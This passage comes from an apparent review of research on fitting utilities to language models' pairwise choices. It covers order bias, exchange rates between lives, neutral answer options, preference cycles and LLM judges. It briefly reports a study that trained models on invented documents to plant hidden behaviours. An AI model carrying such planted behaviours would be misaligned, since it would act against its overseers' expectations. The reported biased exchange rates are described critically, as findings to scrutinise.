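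Both findings would also be expected if the models had preferences weaker than their order bias. With a fixed order bonus like the one described earlier, a model will usually answer "A" in both orders when the true gap is smaller than the bonus, and will choose consistently when the gap is larger. Averaging would improve the predictions here too, because it cancels much of the bias.

Reading the answers as true indifference can also lead to a contradiction. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for a car against $2,500, and also for a car against $4,000, that reading would make it indifferent between $2,500 and $4,000, but it would presumably choose the larger amount every time.

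Autenrieth adopts the same interpretation. GPT-5.1 split evenly on 10% of pairs, was unanimous on 74%, and fell in between on the other 16%. If random choice had produced all the even splits, it should also have produced 6–4 or 7–3 splits on about 26% of pairs. Many of the even splits therefore probably came from a fixed habit, such as always choosing the same letter.

Chawla and colleagues reduce the influence of particular letters by labeling each pair with two letters drawn at random. The next section covers a more direct test, which gives the model an option to indicate indifference.

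### Exchange rates

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between human lives. To calculate them, the researchers fitted utilities to outcomes that differed in the number of people saved and in who they were. For each group X, they then fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers N:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The slope a measures how much the utility rises with the number of people, and b is the utility of saving one person. Saving N people from group X is worth as much as saving M people from group Y when the two curves give the same utility. Solving for N gives

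N = e^((a_Y ln M + b_Y − b_X) / a_X).

If both groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate N/M is e^((b_Y − b_X)/a). The researchers combined the conversions in both directions to make the rates reciprocal. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Suppose both countries have a slope of 0.5 and saving one person in Japan has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one in the United States. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one. If every standard deviation is 1, the same gap means the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time. The table shows how the exchange rate changes with the fitted slope if the gap stays the same.

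| Fitted slope | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 |

Halving the slope squares the exchange rate. A model with a modest preference for one country can therefore have a very large exchange rate if its utilities depend only weakly on the number of people. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many people are saved. With a slope of 0.6 for Japan and 0.5 for the United States, saving one Japanese person would be worth as much as saving about ten Americans, but saving 100 would be worth as much as saving about 2,500.

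The slope can be wrong even if the language model answers every question sensibly. It may always save ten Americans rather than one, but choose inconsistently between ten Americans and one Japanese person. The first kind of comparison implies a steep slope and the second a shallow one. A Thurstonian model with independent draws has trouble fitting both, as with the child choosing among the two bicycles and the pony. The fitted slope is then a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the researchers included.

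Mazeika and colleagues excluded groups whose fitted curves had a mean squared error above 0.05. This removes groups with scattered points but can keep those with flat curves, which produce the most extreme rates. For example, a group whose utilities varied by about 0.2 around a horizontal line would pass, with an error of about 0.04.

*frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a 2025 forum post by the blogger Arctotherium, applies a similar method to newer models. GPT-5's exchange rates were close to equal for every racial group except white people, whose lives counted for a twentieth as much as the others'. In the rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a white life was worth an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. The rates for xAI's Grok 4 Fast were about equal across the groups.

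Of the immigration categories that Arctotherium tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same post, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value and "illegal aliens" the second lowest, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. At least some of these exchange rates therefore reflect the connotations of a phrase, so they may not predict how the model would treat the people the phrase describes.

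### Correlations between wordings

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering records. In each case the new mean utilities correlated highly with the old ones, and the correlations were far above those for randomly generated utilities.

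Utilities from two wordings can be highly correlated over a wide range of outcomes even if outcomes with similar utilities often swap places. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between wordings would be 0.92, but two outcomes whose true utilities were 0.2 apart would swap places 43% of the time. Random utilities are also a weak baseline, since any model will beat them if it ranks clearly bad outcomes, such as an asteroid strike, below clearly good ones, such as a free kayak, in both wordings.

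Prompts that assign the model a character can change its utilities much more. When the researchers asked a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes separate Thurstonian fits over 6,000 tasks for a model's usual assistant character and six others, including an evil one and a slacker. Fitted utilities therefore describe a model together with the character it is playing.

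The study also rescaled each character's utilities before comparing them, because the zero point and unit of each fit are arbitrary. The fits can show that one character ranks mathematics higher among its tasks than another character does, but not that it likes mathematics more than the other does.

### Measuring damage and testing new outcomes

Some researchers now use fitted utilities to check whether further training has damaged a model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on invented documents to give them particular hidden behaviours. They then fitted utilities to choices among 500 items and calculated decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other.

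Training the finished version of Qwen3-14B directly on the documents lowered its decisiveness from 65.3% to 33.4%. On average, the fit gave the favoured item an 83% chance of winning before the training and 67% afterwards. Training an earlier version of the model and adding the resulting changes to the finished one lowered decisiveness less, to 44.5%.

Low decisiveness can have several causes. A model would score zero if it chose at random, always answered "A", or made choices that formed the 90% cycle in the earlier example. A change in the score means that the choices have changed, but researchers have to look at the individual answers to find out how.

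Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcomes. They took 100 of the original outcomes and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They had a range of models, including the one that wrote the ladders, compare every step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. If a model prefers the higher steps, it should choose them over a given statement at least as often as it chooses the lower ones.

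Across 16 model configurations, the choice frequencies rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases. But when the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

The triangle inequality limits the fall that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain. If a model chooses the stronger version A+ over the original A 97% of the time, then under such a mixture its probability of choosing A+ over another statement can be at most 3 percentage points lower than its probability of choosing A over that statement. With 20 answers per pair, the smallest fall the researchers could observe was 5 points. Larger falls that recurred when the researchers repeated the questions would count against both any single set of scores and a mixture of consistent rankings.

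However, this test is very strict, because one stray answer can make a whole ladder fail. There was a statistically significant upward trend in 77% of the sequences. A model can also pass by never changing its answer, however strong or weak the outcome is. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but also the smallest share of significant trends, at 58%.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. With reasoning, they passed 58%, 74% and 59% of the time. Three models are too few to overturn the trend Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models, especially since developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. But reasoning greatly improved all three pass rates, so utilities fitted to a model's immediate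 answers may not describe the choices it makes after reasoning.

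## How the answer format changes a model's fitted utilities

Nearly all the fits in the previous section used forced choices. Researchers can test how much this matters by keeping the options the same and changing the question, for example by adding a neutral answer or asking for ratings instead of comparisons. Some of these changes remove preferences that look clear in forced choices.

### Lives by country, with a neutral answer

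Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to choose between saving one person from one country and one person from another, using the same 11 countries as Mazeika and colleagues. In one version, the model answered on a four-point scale, from strongly preferring option A to strongly preferring option B. The other version added a midpoint, "No preference". They asked about every pair three times in each order, which gave 330 answers per scale.

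GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale. If an analyst counted each of those neutral answers as half a win for each side, a Bradley-Terry fit would give all 11 countries the same score, while dropping them would leave no data to fit.

The experiment always compared one life with one life, so it does not test the exchange rates directly. But order bias cannot explain the ranking on the four-point scale, because it would cancel across the two orders. Something about the countries must have affected the answers.

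GPT-4o seems more likely to be following a rule that all lives count equally, which it could not express on the four-point scale, than to be answering "No preference" because its preferences are too slight to mention. To see why, suppose it draws a utility for each option, as in the equal-variance Thurstonian model, and answers "No preference" when the draws are less than t apart. To give that answer 99% of the time for two equally good options, it would need a t of 3.64. It would then also give that answer half the time for options whose mean utilities were 3.64 apart, although in a forced choice it would pick the better one 99.5% of the time.

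### Other changes of format and wording

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries. That threshold is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so the shifts may be small, but they still matter to anyone who uses such surveys to decide which country's opinions a model shares.

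In a third experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Rating each letter separately instead of comparing the two significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did asking for reasons before the rating. Telling the model to answer as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant also changed three, but this is weaker evidence of inconsistency because the hiring manager's prompt mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could be a good reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook.

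Models are also sensitive to the gain and loss wordings that affect people. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' advice when prompts described the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The advice fell into different categories in 34% of comparisons between the two wordings, but in only 7% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording. When the prompt stated the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, the rate between wordings also fell to 7%. In DeKay's experiment on people, complete descriptions removed only part of the effect.

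Many of these changes were not reversals. A model might recommend an action under one wording and make no recommendation under the other. A forced choice cannot record this kind of change, so it can make a model look more stable than it is.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete scenarios. For each question, they measured how often a model favoured a principle across ten paraphrases, and how often its choices in the scenarios followed the same principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

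Some of this difference is not inconsistency, because some scenarios change more than the framing. GPT-4.1 answered that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to make a car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. It chose not to swerve when two people would die instead of one, but that scenario has a different outcome. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenarios, the model had to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate", and GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate. This may show a gender stereotype, but it doesn't contradict a statement about people in general.

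### How often models stay neutral

The rate of neutral answers varies widely with the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with a second ranking, based on its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the questions about values and left those answers out of the ranking. This suggests that the forced answers on the pairs that the model answered neutrally when it could were mostly noise, at least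 as a guide to the dilemmas. If they had reflected slight but real priorities, leaving them out should have lost information.

When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They may have had no firm priorities, but the neutral answers also left little data to correlate. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 decisive comparisons, and it takes at least 15 to link all the values in one ranking. The remaining win rates are also hard to compare, because each value may have been paired with a different set of others.

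In other experiments, models almost never gave neutral answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. When the models had the option to flip a coin, they rarely chose it, and did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

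The models were decisive, but their preferences were not always stable. Swapping the patients' positions changed the preferred patient in up to five of the 14 scenarios, depending on the model. All of these changes occurred in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Reordering the scenarios changed the preferred patient in as many as six of them for one model, which could see its earlier answers in the conversation.

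Training can also change how often a model chooses a neutral answer. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, in some of which the person chose to flip a coin. None of the models had chosen the coin flip before training, but all four often did afterwards. Most of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen one of the options, so the models had learned to express indecision without learning when people are undecided.

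Models might choose a neutral option just to avoid deciding. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on selection problems with known solutions, by adding "none of the above" to the answers. Four models never chose it when one of the other answers was correct. When no other answer was correct, three of them chose it about 60% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it only 3% of the time. The models therefore used the neutral option too little on these problems, but questions about values can't be checked this way because they have no answer key.

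### Why the correlations stay high

Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between wordings, which is compatible with the results above because every wording still required the model to choose one option. None of their checks tested the effect of allowing a neutral answer, which changes what the model can express.

The correlations could also stay high if a whole group of outcomes were reordered. Suppose that 11 of 500 outcomes are lives saved in different countries, and that the standard deviation of their utilities is half that of the whole set. If a new wording reversed the order of those 11 and changed nothing else, the correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.99.

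Most of Mazeika and colleagues' original comparisons were not close. GPT-4o favoured one outcome about 90% of the time on average, so a neutral option would probably have changed few of its answers. A neutral option matters much more for comparisons between similar outcomes, such as saving one person or another, and those comparisons produced the most disturbing results.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models always preferred an investment that was better on both counts, and they rarely chose in cycles. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change the odds between the original two, contrary to Luce's axiom. Exchange rates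 between lives depend on the strength of preferences as well as their order, so a change of format can alter them even if the ranking stays the same.

### What a neutral answer means

A model may answer "no preference" when it can, but favour one option when it has to choose. The forced choice might reveal a slight but real preference that the model has learned not to state. Developers train models to avoid discriminating by nationality, race or sex, and this training might change a model's stated preferences more than its actual ones. Alternatively, the forced choice might create the preference. When the model has to pick something, a faint association with a word may decide the answer, even if that association affects nothing else the model does.

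Khan and colleagues favour the second explanation, and describe models' answers as largely constructed in response to the question format. Some of Gu and colleagues' results fit the first better. Although it was prompted to pick a side, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. It did choose in the concrete scenarios.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues came closest to testing the two explanations in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026). They gave models questions about gender with two possible answers, then added a third, "Prefer not to answer", and checked whether the remaining choices still favored one side. The table shows their results averaged over ten models. The gap is the difference between the percentages of choices for the two sides, leaving out neutral answers.

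| Question (name of the test) | Neutral answers, when allowed | Gap without neutral option | Gap with neutral option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is more unusual? (StereoSet) | 6% | 59 points | 60 points |
| Which sentence is more unusual? (RedditBias) | 20% | 72 points | 76 points |
| Who made a toxic remark? (DecodingTrust) | 29% | 89 points | 94 points |
| Who should get an advantage? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 87% | 26 points | 19 points |
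| Whom does an ambiguous story describe? (BBQ) | 95% | 23 points | 12 points |

Marcuzzi and colleagues' conclusion that the neutral option has only a marginal effect, and that models' preferences persist despite it, holds for the first three tests, where models seldom used the option. But on BBQ, where they nearly always used it, the gap shrank by more than five points for nine of the ten models.

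The remaining gaps are also hard to interpret. A model that can decline to answer will presumably do so where its preferences are weakest, so the answers it does give may be lopsided even if it has no hidden preference on the questions it declined. In StereoSet and RedditBias, the model must judge which sentence is unusual, which is closer to a question of fact than of preference.

Models sometimes claimed to be choosing at random. A fair random choice would pick the same option half the time after the options swapped places. On RedditBias, the ten models did so between 61% and 91% of the time, so the content still influenced answers that they described as random. This doesn't show that the models had a hidden preference, because an association strong enough to break a tie would have the same effect.

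To tell the explanations apart, researchers could take the pairs on which a model was neutral and force it to choose, presenting the options in both orders with many different wordings and labels. The same option should keep winning if the model has a hidden preference, whereas the winner should often change with the wording if the format creates the preference.

Researchers could also vary the number of people on each side. If GPT-4o only uses nationality to break ties, it should save two Americans over one Japanese person, even in a forced choice. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the Japanese person until there are about ten Americans on the other side. The prompt should state that whoever the model does not choose will die, because the model could interpret the usual question, which state of the world it would prefer, as a question about which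 piece of news is better.

These tests need a control in which the model has no reason to prefer either option. Buchanan and Foster provided one by asking models to choose between two identical investments. Nine of the 12 models nearly always picked the same letter. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that repeatedly picking the same letter can be a sign of indifference, but it doesn't show that it always is.

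Two countries are never identical, so a better control would use options that differ in ways the model has been told don't matter. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes such a design. The prompt tells a model that a user is indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted finishes. The model then reports the user's preference, makes a forced choice for the user, or chooses from a list that includes indifference. If the model consistently picks vivid finishes when forced to choose, that pattern cannot reflect the user's stated preferences.

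## Tests for cycles in the choices of language models

Mazeika and colleagues reported a cycle rate below 1%, but they used random sets of three outcomes, many of them easy to rank. Two studies from 2026 tested consistency more strictly by estimating choice probabilities for every pair in a set of similar options. Both found evidence against a single set of scores, but their results differ on whether a mixture of rankings fits better.

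### Testing for fixed scores

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on people. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders.

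The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which every fixed-score model satisfies. The researchers sorted the items by Borda score and took every set of three, with i the highest and k the lowest. The shortfall for a set is

max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k),

or zero if that is negative. If a model chose i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80% and i over k 65%, the shortfall would be 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all sets.

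Sampling noise produces some shortfall even when choices follow fixed scores. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each pair's choice probability from the gap between the two Borda scores. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and counted how many had an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

The researchers rejected the hypothesis that each option has a fixed score for nearly every combination of model and task. The result held when they repeated the test within each wording and order, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. The typical excess over noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an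 old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

However, a shortfall does not require a cycle. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can produce a shortfall without a cycle because it gives each option its own standard deviation. Chawla and colleagues include this model among those they reject, but their test applies only to models with the same noise for every option.

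The curve is also only an approximation. If two cities beat the other 48 every time, and one beats the other 90% of the time, their Borda scores differ by 0.016. Two mid-ranked cities could have scores much further apart and still split their comparisons almost evenly. No curve of this kind would fit both pairs, even if fixed scores had produced the data. The researchers' justification for the curve assumes that the true scores are close together, which seems doubtful for a list of cities that starts with New York. The p-values are therefore less reliable than they look, although an excess of several percentage points is probably too large to come from the approximation alone.

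### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model draws on several rankings. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

where the sum runs over rankings k = 1, 2 and so on, up to five. For each answer, the model picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry with that ranking's own scores θ. They included the coin toss because language models sometimes refuse to choose and say they are picking at random.

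To summarise how many rankings a fit uses, they calculate the effective number

exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ).

The value is 2 for two equally common rankings and 1.4 for two rankings with weights of 90% and 10%. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
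| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

These numbers do not track how badly fixed scores failed. OLMo 3 7B had an excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points on half-lives, one of the largest in the study, yet the fit used only one ranking. Gemma 4 31B failed the test on all four tasks, and the fit used one ranking on three of them. The mixture did not capture the cause of those violations.

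On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4's single ranking favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The same method split human answers into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's (correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The human data pool many people, so these rankings may belong to different groups. The older Gemma 3 12B matched neither, and its overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.06 with Gemma 4's.

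The city task has correct answers, which makes it easier to interpret a fit with several rankings. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ranking. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly erratic about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and contrast it with the plural values they see in the Moral Machine results. But the fit looks the same in both cases, and one can't tell from the choices alone whether a model has a second set of values or an unstable opinion about a few items. A Thurstonian model with one ranking and a large standard deviation for Denver might describe the confusion just as well.

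To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden choice probabilities, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, and it gained most on the Moral Machine and half-lives. On cities and jokes the gain was small or absent, even though the fits for most language models used more than one ranking. All the competing statistical models had a single ranking with the same noise for every item, so the gains could also come from noise that is correlated or differs between items. The researchers acknowledge this problem for correlated noise.

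The individual rankings are even harder to identify. Three items have six possible rankings but only three choice probabilities, so many different mixtures produce the same data, and the fitted model's assumptions determine which one results. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, especially when the rankings resembled each other. It also failed when coin tosses dominated. Values such as 4.89 are close to the method's maximum of five, so those language models might have used more rankings if the limit had been higher. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking the rankings against the language models' written reasoning or internal activations, but nobody has yet done this for these fits.

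### Moral trade-offs, one set at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For example, a boy setting traps for stray cats violates physical care, and an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty. The researchers took 42 acts from an existing collection and sorted them into six blocks of seven by how severe people had judged them.

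They analysed each block separately in each order of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model, or 60 sets in total. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first word of its reply, instead of sampling answers. This avoids sampling error, but the models could not reason before answering.

They checked each set against three conditions. A set has a weak ranking if the model's choices follow one ranking at least half the time for every pair, and a decisive ranking if they do so at least 90% of the time. For the mixture condition, they searched by computer for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities.

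| Model | Weak ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings | Mixture fits the average of all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | no |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | |

A weak ranking existed in 60% of sets, compared with the 0.24% expected if the favoured act in each pair were random. Most of the 24 sets that failed came close, with 15 containing only one cycle of three principles. Together the 24 contain 39 such cycles, out of 2,100 sets of three in the whole study. The overall cycle rate was 1.9%, not much higher than in *Utility Engineering*. Many sets can fail despite this low rate because each set of seven principles contains 35 sets of three, and a cycle in any of them rules out a weak ranking.

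The order of presentation mattered more. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In the fifth block, Gemini ranked physical care worst and loyalty least bad in one order. Reversing the order also reversed its ranking, apart from one swap in the middle. Such a ranking is weak evidence of the model's priorities, however well it satisfies the conditions. If the experimenter always lists the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" will have a perfectly decisive ranking, and reversing the sequence will reverse the ranking.

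Averaging the 12 sets for each model gave a much tidier picture. Four of the five models then had a weak ranking and also satisfied the mixture condition. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last, as for most people in an earlier study. Yet none of Gemini's 12 separate sets had satisfied the mixture condition. The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also matched none of their separate sets. (The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its own table lists that model's averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block.)

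If several sets of choice rates each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. The average can also fit when none of the individual sets does. In the earlier example, A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% and A beats C 60%, and no mixture of rankings fits these rates. No mixture fits the mirror image either, with rates of 5%, 5% and 40%. The average of the two is 50% for every pair, which a mixture does fit.

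Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging. That seems too strong, since averaging unrelated answers would not give four models almost the same order out of 5,040 possible orders. The severity of the acts is a more likely explanation. On average across the six blocks, human raters judged the violations of physical care worst, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini has the same top two and bottom two principles. The models may have agreed that hurting animals is worse than praising a rival team, without ranking care above loyalty in general.

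### Why one study favours mixtures

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Bradley-Terry scores fail as exact descriptions in both studies. Every fixed-score model is a special case of a mixture of rankings, so the 47 sets that failed the mixture condition also rule out fixed scores, along with the Thurstonian model with separate standard deviations.

The percentages also don't show that one ranking explained the moral choices better than several. When choices are nearly certain, the mixture condition is much stricter than the weak one and can be harder to meet than even the decisive one. For example, a model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time has a decisive ranking, but a mixture would require it to choose A over C at least 98% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 both had sets that passed the decisive test but failed the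 mixture test.

Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture of several rankings predicts choices better than a single ranking. A wrong mixture can pass this easier test. They also fitted the mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, which favours mixtures for the reason just given, so some of the rankings they found may hold only for particular prompts. They checked the test of fixed scores within fixed wordings and orders, but not the mixture fits.

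The two studies also shared no models or items, and they obtained probabilities differently. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, and a model that reasons differently on each attempt may follow different rankings. Reading the first word of an immediate answer would miss this. Fitting mixtures separately for each wording and order, with and without reasoning, would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the method.

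### Language models as judges

Cycles matter in practice when developers use one language model to judge the answers of others. Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single baseline and ranking the models by how often they beat it. If the judge's choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, any baseline would give the same order, apart from ties and sampling noise.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of this kind. They had a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle for 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 21% to 23% of instructions, little better than the 25% expected from coin tosses, and the order of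 the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where swapping the answers made no difference, so order was not the only cause.

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over instructions. But when Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% held the same position in any two rankings. Some of these changes must be noise, because a win rate near one half over about 800 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar win rates. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores slightly raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

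A bad baseline can distort a ranking even without cycles. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines with five judges, using about 866,000 comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with the ranking from all pairs was 0.96 for the best baseline and 0.82 for the worst. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts don't distinguish the other models. Middling models made better baselines. The choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

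A low average cycle rate can also hide high rates on particular inputs. In Gupta and Kumar (2026), *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three formed cycles, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. This is again partly because each article has 56 sets of three, so a 1% rate spread evenly would affect about 43% of articles. But the cycles were not spread evenly. On its worst article, Mistral Small gave cyclic verdicts for 30% of the sets, more than the 25% expected from random choices.

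One remedy is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the order of the options is reversed. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that swapping two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Among sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. But for the most biased judges, only 117 to 161 of the 800 sets met this condition, presumably those with the clearest differences in quality.

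A judge without cycles can still be unreliable. If it made up a new random ranking in every run, its verdicts would be transitive within each run but unrelated between runs. Another judge might repeat the same cycles in every run and so always produce the same ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both cycles and stability between runs when models decided which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients doctors should see first. Llama gave the fewest cyclic answers, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

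## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do

A language model's choices can be stable, free of cycles and easy to predict from fitted utilities, and still have no connection to anything else it does. In most experiments on utilities so far, the model only said which of two options it preferred, and its answer had no consequences. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the utilities guide behaviour.

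### Open questions and advice

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether they chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

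The result does show that the utilities are more than a product of the "A or B" format. If a question had ten possible answers, a random choice would match the top one only 10% of the time. But naming a painting is only stating a preference, and a model might give the same answer in both formats because it has read more about one painting than the others. The score also counts any answer other than the top one as a miss, no matter how close it was.

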